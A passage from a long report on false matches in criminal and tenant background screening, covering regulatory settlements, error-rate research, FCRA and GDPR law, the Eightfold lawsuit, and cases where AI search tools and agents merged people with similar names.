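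RentGrow's dispute procedure made such an error harder to correct. When an applicant disputed a record, the company verified the match using the same Accurint data, which it had kept. If the broker's file had caused the error, the second check would repeat it and seem to confirm the original match. New evidence, such as a birth date in the court's own file, could reveal the error.

When applicants asked for their files, RentGrow allegedly did not disclose the names and addresses from Accurint or identify Accurint as a source. Teresa would see the fraud conviction but not the name "Luz" that had linked it to her, so she would not know which detail was wrong or which company to ask to correct it.

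The Department of Justice alleged that RentGrow hid an important source, not that Accurint's data caused a false match in any particular case. The complaint also does not establish how often brokers mix files. How the error would spread is clear enough, though, whether the added details come from a broker or from an agent's web search.

### Penalties and remedies

The CFPB announced $6 million in compensation and a $2.5 million penalty in the Sterling case. According to the FTC, AppFolio settled for $4.25 million and RentGrow for $2.25 million. The table lists these alongside the other cases.

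| Company and year | Main failure alleged | Civil penalty | Compensation | What the settlement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HireRight, 2012 | Matches despite a different middle name or birth date | $2.6 million | None | Reasonable procedures for accuracy and prompt handling of disputes |
| GIS and affiliate, 2015 | No required middle names, no policy for common names | $2.5 million | $10.5 million | Matching by middle name, an outside consultant, regular audits |
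| RealPage, 2018 | Exact match on last name only | $3 million | None | Reasonable procedures for accuracy, compliance reports |
| Sterling, 2019 | Match on two identifiers, or on name and address | $2.5 million | $6 million | An end to the alleged practices |
| AppFolio, 2020 | No adequate check of a vendor's matches | $4.25 million | None | Reasonable procedures for accuracy, no evictions or non-convictions over seven years old |
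| TransUnion and subsidiary, 2023 | Duplicate, outdated and sealed eviction cases | $4 million | $11 million | Procedures against these errors, disclosure of data sources |
| RentGrow, 2026 | Duplicate cases, undisclosed broker data | $2.25 million | None | Procedures against duplicates, honest statements about disputes |

The three cases that involved the CFPB included compensation, unlike the four that the FTC pursued without the CFPB. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the AppFolio settlement partly because it included no compensation. He complained in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2020) that the settlement valued the harm to tenants at $0. He also wanted the Department of Justice to investigate whether false matches between people with similar names amounted to housing discrimination, since many names are associated with an ethnic group.

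Chopra worried that screening companies have a market incentive to maximize false positives. The penalties are too small to do much to offset that incentive. AppFolio's $4.25 million penalty was less than 2% of its 2019 revenue from all its services. RentGrow's penalty equals the legal maximum for about 450 violations, although the company sells reports to thousands of landlords and property managers. GIS and its affiliate expected to pay each affected person about $1,000, which is also small for someone who lost a job.

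Most of the orders also let the company choose its matching rule, requiring "reasonable procedures" without specifying how many identifiers must match or what error rate is acceptable. RealPage said its settlement required no change to its current practices. The GIS order was the most specific about method, and it was the one the industry's lawyers criticized as too detailed.

### How often reports are wrong

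Measuring the error rate in screening reports requires establishing the true records of a group of people and comparing them with what screening companies report. Enforcement cases can't be used to estimate that rate, because regulators choose them for their errors.

Sarah Lageson of Rutgers University and Robert Stewart of the University of Maryland studied the criminal records of 101 people in New Jersey for *The Problem with Criminal Records* (2024), published in *Criminology*. For each person, they obtained the official state record, a report from a screening company regulated by the FCRA, and a report from an unregulated "people search" website. They also interviewed participants about the results.

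The official record was a good standard of comparison because the state links arrests and charges to a person by fingerprint. According to the University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out*, the private services relied on names, aliases and birth dates.

On the regulated reports, 60% of participants had at least one false positive, meaning a charge that did not appear on the official record. On the unregulated reports, 50% did. Missing charges were more common, affecting 90% of participants on the regulated reports and 92% on the unregulated ones.

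Accurso reports in *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives and Costing Billions of Dollars* that the official records contained 1,323 individual charges. The regulated reports missed 672 of these (51%) and listed 472 that were not in the official records. Those 472 made up about 42% of all charges on the regulated reports. On the people-search reports, 73.5% of the charges were absent from the official records.

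A few people account for many of these extra charges. One man had two drug convictions, from 1986 and 1991. His regulated report added 78 other charges, including convictions for armed robbery, burglary and arson. He accounted for about a sixth of the false positives on the regulated reports. He is apparently the participant who, according to Stewart, once used an alias similar to that of a man with a very long record. The share of people affected is therefore a better guide to how widespread the problem was than the share of charges.

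Another participant had worked for the same company for almost 30 years when it began checking current employees and fired him. He lost his next job too, after a background check wrongly linked him to an assault on a police officer in another state. The offender had the same name and birthday, and three of the last four digits of their Social Security numbers matched. Two strangers will match on exactly three of four random digits about once in 280 times, compared with once in 10,000 for all four. Treating one wrong digit as a typing error therefore removes most of the protection the number provides.

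The study's false positives include more than misidentification. A charge could be missing from the official record because it belonged to a different person, or because the private company had kept a case that the state had since removed. The state record covers only New Jersey, so a genuine charge from elsewhere could also look false unless the interview cleared it up. The official record can also contain mistakes.

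The sample also limits how far the 60% figure can be generalized. Every participant had at least one prior charge, and legal aid organizations referred them to the study, possibly because some were already having trouble with their records. Even if the 101 participants had been a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Each type of report also came from only one provider, and another company's reports might be more or less accurate.

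Most importantly, the study excludes people who have never faced a charge. Any criminal record in their reports is false, but the study can't show how often they are given someone else's. The rate is probably much lower than for people who have been charged, because they have usually given courts no aliases that could match a stranger's record, and they have no true charges that a report could garble.

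The regulated reports in this study missed half of the charges and wrongly added hundreds of others. This weakens the industry's argument that loose matching is needed to catch dangerous applicants, since reports that justify loose matching this way should at least catch most charges. Lageson and Stewart did not test different matching rules, so their results don't show whether a stricter rule would have missed more. But the results do show that a company can make many errors of both kinds at once, which suggests that better data and closer checking would help more than making the matching rules stricter or looser.

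### What a low dispute rate can show

Screening companies often defend their accuracy by pointing out that applicants dispute only a small share of reports. RealPage's remark about a minuscule fraction is a similar argument. A low dispute rate is some evidence of accuracy, because an applicant who loses an apartment over a stranger's burglary has a strong reason to complain, and a company whose reports were mostly wrong would surely hear about it.

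But an error leads to a dispute only if the applicant learns of it and objects. Suppose a company sells a million reports a year, of which 80,000 list a criminal record, and 10,000 of those list a record that belongs to someone else. If half the affected applicants learn of the error and a fifth of those file a dispute, the company receives 1,000 valid disputes. It can truthfully say that only 0.1% of its reports led to a valid dispute, even though one in eight of the reports that listed a criminal record listed someone else's.

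These numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a gap. A landlord may receive only a recommendation to decline, and many applicants never see the report behind it. Some who do see it give up on correcting it. Accurso describes what Lageson and Stewart call "systems avoidance", in which people live with the consequences of false data because it is so hard to correct.

A screening company's own procedures also affect how many disputes it counts. The FTC alleged that HireRight would not investigate a dispute until the applicant had a copy of the report. RentGrow classified complaints about duplicate records as "invalid" and, until about January 2024, neither investigated them nor passed them on to the supplier. If a company leaves such complaints out of its statistics, its dispute rate will fall even if its reports are no more accurate.

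The disputes that do get through are often justified. Between 2010 and 2014, nearly 70% of the criminal-history disputes that applicants filed with GIS changed the report in some way. That figure includes minor corrections, and it can't be applied to undisputed reports because people with a good case are more likely to complain. Still, such a high rate makes it hard to dismiss disputes as attempts by guilty applicants to clear their names.

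Relying on disputes can also leave people out of a settlement. According to Chopra, Sterling had to look for affected applicants partly by analyzing its own dispute records. Someone who never learned why an employer had rejected them would not appear in those records.

A company could measure its accuracy more directly by checking every adverse finding in a random sample of its reports, disputed or not, against the court file. The GIS order required an audit program to test the accuracy of reports, with a review at least twice a year. Outsiders have rarely had access to such figures. When the Associated Press (2011) asked leading screening companies how many records they had to correct each year, most would not say. In 2020, Chopra was still urging the FTC to make companies report specific measures, such as the dispute rate for criminal records, and to publish them.

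## The legal duty of accuracy and whom it binds

Most of the settlements with screening companies required "reasonable procedures", a phrase that comes from the FCRA. Under section 1681e(b) of Title 15, a consumer reporting agency that prepares a report must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person. A company that follows such procedures can therefore attribute a stranger's conviction to an applicant without breaking this rule.

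### Inaccurate reports and unreasonable procedures

An applicant who sues under this rule generally has to prove that the report was inaccurate, that the company's procedures were unreasonable, and that the error did some harm. Austin Fraase, whose report listed his twin's speeding conviction, lost because the Eighth Circuit found the company's procedures reasonable.

In *Smith v. LexisNexis Screening Solutions* (2016), the Sixth Circuit upheld a jury's finding of negligence and an award of $75,000 to David Smith, a job applicant. His report had included the criminal record of another David Smith with the same birth date but a different middle name. The company had not required a middle name. As the CFPB notes, the court observed that more than 125,000 people named David Smith live in the United States.

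Courts often judge a procedure by weighing the harm an error could do against the cost of preventing it. At RealPage's figure of $7, checking every record by hand might be a heavy burden for a company whose reports sell for about $30. The expense is much easier to defend if it is limited to convictions that match a common name and have no middle name to confirm the match.

The Sixth Circuit threw out a further $300,000 in punitive damages because it found the error negligent but not willful. An applicant who proves negligence can recover only actual losses, which may be hard to document. For a willful violation, the Act also allows punitive damages and $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of loss, which makes large class actions worth bringing. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that recklessness counts as willfulness, but that a company isn't reckless if it follows a reasonable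 but mistaken reading of an unclear law.

A stricter rule, section 1681k, applies when an agency compiles public records for an employer and they are likely to hurt the applicant's chances. The agency must either notify the applicant, when it sends the report, that it is reporting public records and to whom, or maintain "strict procedures" to ensure that the records are complete and up to date. For an arrest or conviction, this means reporting its current status.

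If a company reports Teresa's theft charge to an employer without saying it was dismissed, the record is out of date, and the company must either follow strict procedures or notify Teresa. If it sends the same record to her landlord, only the general accuracy rule applies. Even for jobs, a company can choose to send the notice, which may reach Teresa after the employer has read about the charge.

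### A match that comes with a warning

A report can present a doubtful match as fact, or it can disclose the doubt. The outcome of *Erickson v. First Advantage*, the Little League case described earlier, depended on this difference. In its report on Keith Dodgson, who sued under the surname Erickson, the screening company First Advantage included his father's entry on the sex-offender registry. But the company stated that only the first and last names matched, that the record might not be Dodgson's, and that the league should check the registry's website.

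The Eleventh Circuit ruled for First Advantage in 2020, holding that a report must be factually correct and must not mislead a reasonable reader. First Advantage's report met both requirements because someone with his name was on the registry and the report did not claim that he was that person. Because the report was accurate, the court did not need to decide whether name-only matching was a reasonable procedure.

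In a 2021 opinion, the CFPB concluded that a consumer reporting agency that relies on name-only matching is not using reasonable procedures. It cited a 2014 FTC settlement with InfoTrack, which had matched job applicants to sex-offender registries by name alone.

The two positions are compatible in principle, because the court asked whether one report was inaccurate and the CFPB asked whether a method was good enough. In practice, they can lead to different results for the same company. A company that adds a clear warning to every name-only match has a strong defense against an applicant's lawsuit under *Erickson*, even if it sends out many records that belong to other people. A regulator could still object to the method, since the wording of section 1681e(b) requires reasonable procedures without first requiring an inaccurate report.

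The Eleventh Circuit's approach usefully rewards companies for disclosing doubt, but it depends on a reader who sees the warning and can act on it. The league in *Erickson* could check the registry, whereas a landlord who receives only a code has nothing to check. The case gives little support to a company that leaves the warning out of what the landlord sees. The same applies to an AI-written profile. "A Teresa Morales was convicted of fraud in Cleveland; only the name matches" might be accurate under this test, but "Morales has a fraud conviction" would not be.

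### The withdrawal of the CFPB's opinion

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew the name-only opinion along with 66 other guidance documents. In its notice, the CFPB said it wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance, and complained that many of its documents had gone beyond the statutes. It did not say that this opinion was one of them, and it gave no reason specific to name matching. It left open the possibility of restoring some of the documents.

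The withdrawal did not change the statute or the court decisions that interpret it. In one of those decisions, *Cortez v. Trans Union*, the Third Circuit upheld a ruling against the credit bureau TransUnion for matching a customer to a government sanctions list by name alone. According to the CFPB, TransUnion's files contained information showing that the resulting alert was not about her.

The withdrawal may matter more for damages. In *Safeco*, the Supreme Court took into account that neither the appeals courts nor the FTC had given the company authoritative guidance. RealPage similarly complained about missing guidance in 2018. With the opinion gone, a company that matches by name alone can argue somewhat more persuasively that it was careless at worst, although *Cortez* makes this argument hard to sustain.

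The CFPB announced in the same notice that it was reducing enforcement. The FTC and the Department of Justice can still enforce the Act, and did so against RentGrow in July 2026. But that case concerned duplicate records and an undisclosed data source, so it leaves open whether either agency would now sue over name-only matching alone. Much of the enforcement of the accuracy rule therefore falls to applicants and their lawyers.

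### Who can sue over a false match

TransUnion kept using name matching after *Cortez*, which led to a much larger case. In 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer's credit report on him carried a warning that his name potentially matched one on the Treasury Department's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people American businesses may not deal with. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The dealer refused to sell him the car, and his wife bought it instead.

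Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained similar alerts, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. During the period covered by the lawsuit, TransUnion had sent businesses reports on 1,853 of them but not on the other 6,332.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 class members whose false alerts TransUnion had sent to third parties could sue for damages in federal court over its matching procedures. The majority held that the Constitution requires a concrete harm as well as a violation of a statute. It compared a false alert that is never sent to anyone to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer.

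TransUnion also argued that "potential match" was literally true. The majority answered that being labeled a potential terrorist does much the same harm as being labeled a terrorist. This reasoning is in tension with *Erickson*, but the Supreme Court was deciding only who had suffered enough harm to sue, while the Eleventh Circuit was deciding what makes a report inaccurate. TransUnion's alert also lacked the explanation and instructions that First Advantage had supplied.

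Under *Ramirez*, Teresa can sue in federal court if a screening company links her to the Cleveland fraud case and sends the report to her landlord. She probably can't get damages there if the company has only stored the false link in its database, even though the next landlord may see it. State courts set their own rules on who may sue, and Justice Thomas pointed out in dissent that such claims could move there.

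### Whether an AI-compiled profile is a consumer report

All of these duties apply only if the profile is a consumer report from a consumer reporting agency. The main test of this for AI products is the lawsuit against the hiring platform Eightfold, which two rejected applicants, Kistler and Bhaumik, filed in a California state court in January 2026. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" and that employers often discard low scorers' applications unread. The claims mostly concern missing disclosures and the lack of any way to dispute errors, but if Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, it also owes the duty of accuracy.

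To win, the applicants have to establish each part of the statutory definition. The subject matter is probably the easiest part, since information on a person's character is enough. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), Eightfold's software allegedly labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert". The use of the scores also seems to fit, since an employer that sorts applicants by score is using the score as a factor in hiring. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) nevertheless calls the attempt to treat a match score as a consumer report a new step, since most earlier disputes over such tools were about discrimination and transparency.

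The parties disagree more about whether Eightfold "assembles or evaluates" information on applicants. Kistler and Bhaumik quote its marketing, which describes profiles of more than a billion people and data from public sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub. They also allege that it collects location data and records of online activity. Eightfold's spokesperson replied that the company uses only what candidates provide or employers share, Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*.

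Both accounts could be partly true. Eightfold might have trained its model on a billion profiles from elsewhere and then scored each applicant using only the résumé and the employer's data. Whether it assembles information would then depend on whether training a model counts as assembling.

The CFPB addressed this in Circular 2024-06, its guidance on "background dossiers" and algorithmic scores for workers. Under the circular, as Kistler and Bhaumik quote it, a company could be assembling or evaluating information if it collects data on people to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers, or if it generates scores using public data or data from its other customers. That reading would help the applicants considerably, but the CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025. A court may still find its reasoning persuasive, though it would have to reach the same conclusion from the statute.

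The other serious dispute is whether Eightfold's purpose is to supply reports to others. In its motion to dismiss, Eightfold describes itself as a maker of software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It later added that it neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports, and called the FCRA a solution to "a different problem", according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* makes the same argument by analogy, saying that a company that sells database software doesn't become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it.

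Eightfold's best support is probably *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae*, a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, licensed them software that predicted whether it would buy a given loan. The software wrongly reported that a couple had been through a foreclosure. The court held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because the lenders, not Fannie Mae, used the software to assemble and evaluate information, and because Fannie Mae's purpose was to help them sell it eligible loans. The ruling binds the federal court in California that is hearing the Eightfold case.

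In an earlier case, that court's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2015) rejected a claim by Tracee Sweet, a hospitality worker, that LinkedIn's "reference searches" were consumer reports. These searches showed employers which members had worked with an applicant. The court reasoned partly that LinkedIn gathered the information from its members to help them share it. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) suggests that Eightfold might use a related exception, for information about a company's own dealings with the person.

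Neither precedent fits closely if the allegations against Eightfold are true. Fannie Mae's lenders obtained the credit data themselves, and LinkedIn's members chose to publish their profiles. Eightfold is accused of adding outside data to applications, drawing conclusions about applicants' character and passing them to employers, which is much more than selling a tool. Kistler and Bhaumik also appeal to the Act's history. In 1969 its sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, was worried about a company with dossiers on 45 million people, including their drinking habits and marital troubles. It is hard to argue that Congress did not have this kind of problem in mind just because a computer now gathers the material faster.

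Much therefore depends on facts the court has not yet examined. On a motion to dismiss, a judge normally assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true, so Eightfold's denial of scraping can't settle the matter at this stage. The case moved from state to federal court, and Eightfold filed its last brief in July 2026. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* reports that the court then canceled an August hearing, choosing to decide on the written arguments instead, and had not yet ruled. The article also warns employers that a ruling for the applicants would recognize a duty that had existed all along, including toward people those employers had already rejected.

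A victory for Eightfold would not necessarily exempt companies that sell AI-written background reports from the duty of accuracy. A business that searches the web for a named person, writes up what it finds and sells the result to employers fits the definition much better than a résumé-scoring tool. The FTC took this view in 2012, when the people-search website Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle charges that it had sold recruiters profiles compiled from social media and other sources. Spokeo had added a notice telling customers not to use the profiles for hiring, but the FTC considered it insufficient.

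### When the employer runs its own agent

Suppose a manager at the bookkeeping firm types Teresa's name into a general-purpose agent instead of buying a report on her, and the agent finds the Cleveland fraud case and attributes it to her. The firm has assembled the information for its own use and has not furnished it to anyone else, so it is not a consumer reporting agency. Its duties to ask permission, send a copy and wait before rejecting her apply only when it uses a consumer report. Unless the agent's provider counts as a consumer reporting agency, nobody involved owes Teresa "maximum possible accuracy" under the FCRA.

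It is unclear whether the duty of accuracy binds the provider. It charges a fee, and its system gathers information about Teresa and delivers it to someone else. But a provider whose product also plans holidays and writes code can plausibly argue that its purpose isn't to furnish consumer reports, and under *Zabriskie* it could add that the manager ran the search. A vendor that advertises its agent for screening applicants has a weaker argument, because the advertising shows that purpose. Its position is weaker still if it selects the sources or keeps a database of people.

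This gap gives employers an incentive to use less reliable searches. A firm that buys a report from a company with careful matching takes on legal duties that it may avoid by relying on an agent's unchecked search, even though that search's finding is more likely to be wrong and Teresa is less likely to hear of it. Discrimination law still applies to the decision, and defamation law may apply to the accusation.

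California partly closes the gap by generally requiring employers that collect an applicant's public records without using an agency, such as arrest and conviction records, to give the applicant a copy within seven days. Applicants can waive this right, but the employer must still provide the copy if it rejects them because of the records. The rule gives Teresa a chance to object to the fraud conviction, but it may not cover an invented embezzlement, since no public record of it exists.

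### The European rules

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds any "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data, whether or not they count as a reporting agency. An employer in Berlin that uses an agent to research an applicant is a controller, and so is a company that sells such research on its own account.

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The standard depends on how the controller uses the data, so a loose match might be tolerable in a mailing list but unacceptable in a hiring decision. The controller must also be able to show that it complied, whereas an American applicant normally has to prove that the company's procedures were unreasonable. The privacy group noyb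 relied on this article when it complained that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, as a murderer.

The GDPR's "every reasonable step" requirement is a standard of reasonableness, with no set error rate or minimum number of identifiers. Article 10 makes a bigger difference for criminal records because it restricts who may process them. Data on convictions and offenses may be processed only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law specifically authorizes it and provides safeguards for the people concerned. Only an official authority may control a comprehensive register of convictions. The privately owned national databases that American screening companies search would mostly be illegal in the EU.

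The EU's Court of Justice has read Article 10 broadly. In 2019 it held that the article covers information about criminal proceedings even if the offense was never established in court, so Teresa's dismissed charge would qualify. In 2024 it ruled in a case where Endemol Shine Finland, a television producer, had asked a Finnish court to tell it orally about any criminal proceedings against a contestant. It held that a court may not disclose such data on request without requiring the requester to show a specific interest in it.

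The Court of Justice has also ruled on a question similar to the one in the Eightfold case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In 2023 the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score, so the GDPR's limits on such decisions apply to the company that produced it.

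These rules restrict the supply of criminal data, so they should prevent many false matches that American law only addresses afterwards. They don't stop an agent from finding an old newspaper story and attaching it to the wrong applicant. An employer that lets this happen in Europe has probably broken the law, but the applicant still has to discover that the search took place. Articles 14 and 15 require controllers to tell people about data obtained from elsewhere and to give them a copy on request, subject to some exceptions, but an employer that ignores the accuracy rule may well ignore these duties too.

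## How language models merge different people into one

A screening company's software attaches a stranger's record to an applicant at one identifiable point, when it compares the record with the applicant's details and its rule accepts the match. An AI agent that researches an applicant by name may never make that comparison, and it can merge the applicant with a namesake at several points as it searches, takes notes and writes.

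A model can also conflate people within a single source by giving one person in a story another's role. Checking birth dates, which can expose a merger of two people, won't catch this error because the story does mention the applicant.

### From the search box to the finished profile

Suppose the manager at the bookkeeping firm asks an agent to look into "Teresa Morales, Columbus, bookkeeper". The agent sends some version of those words to a search engine, which ranks pages by how well they match the words, not by which Teresa Morales they describe. About 1,000 people have that name, so many of the results will be about other people.

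One result is a newspaper story about the Cleveland woman, who kept the books for a charity. At first the agent sees only the snippet, the line or two of text that a search engine shows under each link, which reads "Ohio bookkeeper Teresa Morales pleaded guilty to fraud on Tuesday". Her age and city appear further down in the story. The snippet matches the manager's request on name, state and occupation, and nothing in it conflicts with the request. If the agent accepts the match, it merges the two women into one person without opening a page.

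Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, describe a run that went wrong in this way. An agent using the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6 was asked to find a person's surname from a few clues. One clue was a 2022 article about how people on social media, including a senior from the person's old school, had mocked the person as ugly. The first search returned a snippet from a crossword-solving site that repeated this clue but attached it to a South Sudanese economist. The agent then searched for South Sudanese economists, settled on a real one, and added his name to the original clues in later searches. It gave his surname as the answer without ever confirming the mockery or the clues about a spouse, but the correct answer was a different person.

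Research agents in general seem to give too much weight to what they find first. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan et al., 2026) tested six agents on 100 tasks selected for provoking errors. The agents relied heavily on early finds and made less use of later material, even when it was more relevant. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors came in the first third of the run. Such chains of errors were uncommon, though. In the five agents whose plans the researchers could see, fewer than 2% of planned steps rested on an earlier false claim.

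Once the agent has accepted the snippet, its next search might be "Teresa Morales bookkeeper fraud Ohio charity". Those words describe the Cleveland woman, so the results do too. The agent finds two more news stories and a court notice. As with a data broker's merged file, the details agree only because they all describe the same wrong woman, but the agreement makes the finding look well supported.

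There may be less online about the applicant. A staff page might show that Teresa spent all of 2021 at a firm in Columbus, but that is one page against four. Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages into clusters and found that agents ignored 84% of the small clusters and 74% of the large ones among the most relevant material. Part of that gap may be an artifact, because they counted a cluster as used if the agent used any passage in it, and large clusters have more passages. If the effect is real, it favors whichever namesake has more press coverage, and criminal trials are heavily covered.

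The last step is writing the profile, usually from notes the agent made by condensing pages between searches. A note like "Morales pleaded guilty to fraud, 2021" omits the age and the city, so even a careful review of the notes would turn up no conflict. The profile then reads, "Morales is a Columbus bookkeeper who pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021," although each half of the sentence is true of a different person. Language models probably make this error so readily because a repeated name does refer to one person in most documents.

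### Battle and MacIsaac

In 2023, Microsoft's search engine Bing was combining two men with similar names. Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran in Maryland who does business as "The Aerospace Professor". Jeffrey Leon Battle belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group who, according to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*, tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The law professor Eugene Volokh ran the search himself and, at least some of the time, got a paragraph that mixed the two men's lives. He described the result in *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*, a post on his legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy.

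The men's names differ in the spelling of the first name and in the middle name Leon. Bing's paragraph, which Slashdot's *ChatGPT-Powered Bing Sued for Libel Over Its AI-Induced Hallucinations* reproduces in part, obscured both differences. It introduced the Aerospace Professor as "Jeffrey", the convicted man's spelling, and then gave only the surname in the sentence about an 18-year prison term for seditious conspiracy. Readers therefore could not tell from the names that the paragraph described two men. In an interview for Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh pointed out that someone reading ordinary search results might see separate stories about a Jeffery and a Jeffrey and realize that they were different men.

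Battle sued Microsoft in July 2023 without a lawyer. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration because Battle had accepted Microsoft's terms of service for an account he opened in 2003. The court paused the lawsuit without deciding whether the paragraph was defamatory.

Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, lost work over a similar error. Leaders of the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, canceled his concert scheduled for 19 December 2025 after reading a summary written by Google's AI at the top of its search results. According to iNFOnews' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*, MacIsaac said the summary described him as convicted of sexual assault and internet luring and listed on the national sex offender registry. None of this was true.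 His only known legal trouble was a marijuana case in 2001, which ended in an absolute discharge.

The convictions came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada. News reports mention only that the two men share a last name. If they had nothing else in common, the match was looser than name-only matching, which also requires the first names to match. Anyone who opened the articles would probably have seen that they were about someone else, but the summary made opening them seem unnecessary.

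Google changed its results, and a search for MacIsaac's name alone stopped producing the accusation. But The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reports that a search for his name together with a town connected to the other man still returned a summary with a sexual assault conviction. That summary no longer appears either. A merger that a company has apparently fixed can return when a search includes one more detail. An agent that had picked up the wrong man's address would have had reason to include that town, though a person checking MacIsaac would not.

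The First Nation apologized and told MacIsaac he would be welcome to perform there in future. In February 2026 he sued Google in Ontario for at least $1.5 million, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports. He ended the lawsuit on 29 July, according to Ridder's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*, so no court tested his claims.

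Both men were able to find out what had been said about them. Battle could search his own name and see the paragraph, and the First Nation told MacIsaac why it had canceled. An ordinary applicant would not find out if a prospective employer read such a summary and moved on to the next candidate.

### The right story and the wrong role

Martin Bernklau spent decades reporting on criminal trials around Tübingen, in southern Germany. In 2024 he asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot about himself, and it described him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered, including child abuse. This probably happened because his byline was on the articles. German newspapers often withhold a defendant's full name, so the reporter's may be the only full name on the page. Local prosecutors declined to pursue his complaint on the ground that no person had written the accusations.

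Brian Hood, an Australian, had helped expose bribery at a company that printed banknotes. ChatGPT falsely described him as one of the guilty and said he had gone to prison. In 2023 Hood, by then a mayor, threatened to sue ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, but he never took the case to court. ChatGPT at that time normally answered from its training and did not search the web, so nobody can trace the error to a particular source. ChatGPT seems to have confused Hood's role with that of the offenders. This is an inference, but a strong one, because he really was connected to the scandal.

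Comparing identifiers would not have helped either man, because the name, occupation and city were all correct. Somebody had to read who did what to whom to find the error.

This matters for applicants because court files and crime stories name many people besides the accused. If Teresa had noticed a client's missing money, reported it and testified at the trial, her name would appear in the coverage next to the word "embezzlement". An eviction case names the landlord as well as the tenant. A screening company's database normally has a separate field for the defendant, which makes this mistake harder to make, but in a newspaper story only the sentences show who played which role.

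Swapping a person's role in a case is a different error from misreporting its outcome, although both can arise from a single accurate source. In June 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* described claims that Sergii Grybniak had brought against Google and X. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had accused him of fraud and of selling crypto tokens without registering them. A court found against him only on registration, and he settled the rest without admitting anything. He alleges that the companies' AI products reported a court ruling that he had committed fraud. The alleged error keeps the right man in the right role but turns an accusation into a finding. An employer could catch it by checking how the case ended, but would have to check the applicant's role in the case to catch errors like those about Bernklau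 or Hood.

### Telling people apart on request

Agents tend to skip checking whether two records describe the same person. Researchers can test this step on its own by giving a model two records and asking it that question. *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) does this with people from the Mongol world, whose names survive in several languages and scripts. Its main comparison uses 108 pairs of mentions, half of which are pairs that refer to the same person.

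Each model first received only the two names, with their languages and scripts. It then received the names with a short description of each person, which gave details such as dates, offices and relatives from the source where the name appeared. It could answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous". In five pairs, two different people had exactly the same name, such as the two recorded as Oghul Qaimish.

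| Model | All 108 pairs correct, names only | All 108 pairs correct, with descriptions | Five identical names, names only | Five identical names, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32% | 100% | None correct, abstained on at least 2 | 5 correct |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 99% | None correct, abstained on all 5 | 5 correct |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 99% | None correct, abstained on all 5 | 4 correct, abstained on 1 |
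| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20% | 100% | None correct, abstained on all 5 | 5 correct |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 88% | None correct, merged all 5 | 5 correct |

When given only names, the five models got none of their 25 answers on the identical names right, but Chen and Zhang count abstentions as wrong. Luna, Sol and Gemini gave no false verdict on any of the 108 pairs, so they must have abstained on all five pairs with identical names. Terra gave three false verdicts in total, so it abstained on at least two of the five. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, never abstained, so it declared each pair of namesakes to be one person.

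The difference between those failures matters a great deal to an applicant, because a merger presents a stranger's conviction as hers, while an abstention keeps it out of her profile or at least marks it as doubtful. Qwen3-8B also had by far the best overall score on names alone, because this scoring method gives more points for guessing than for abstaining. An employer who chose a model by that score would pick the one most likely to attribute a conviction to the wrong person.

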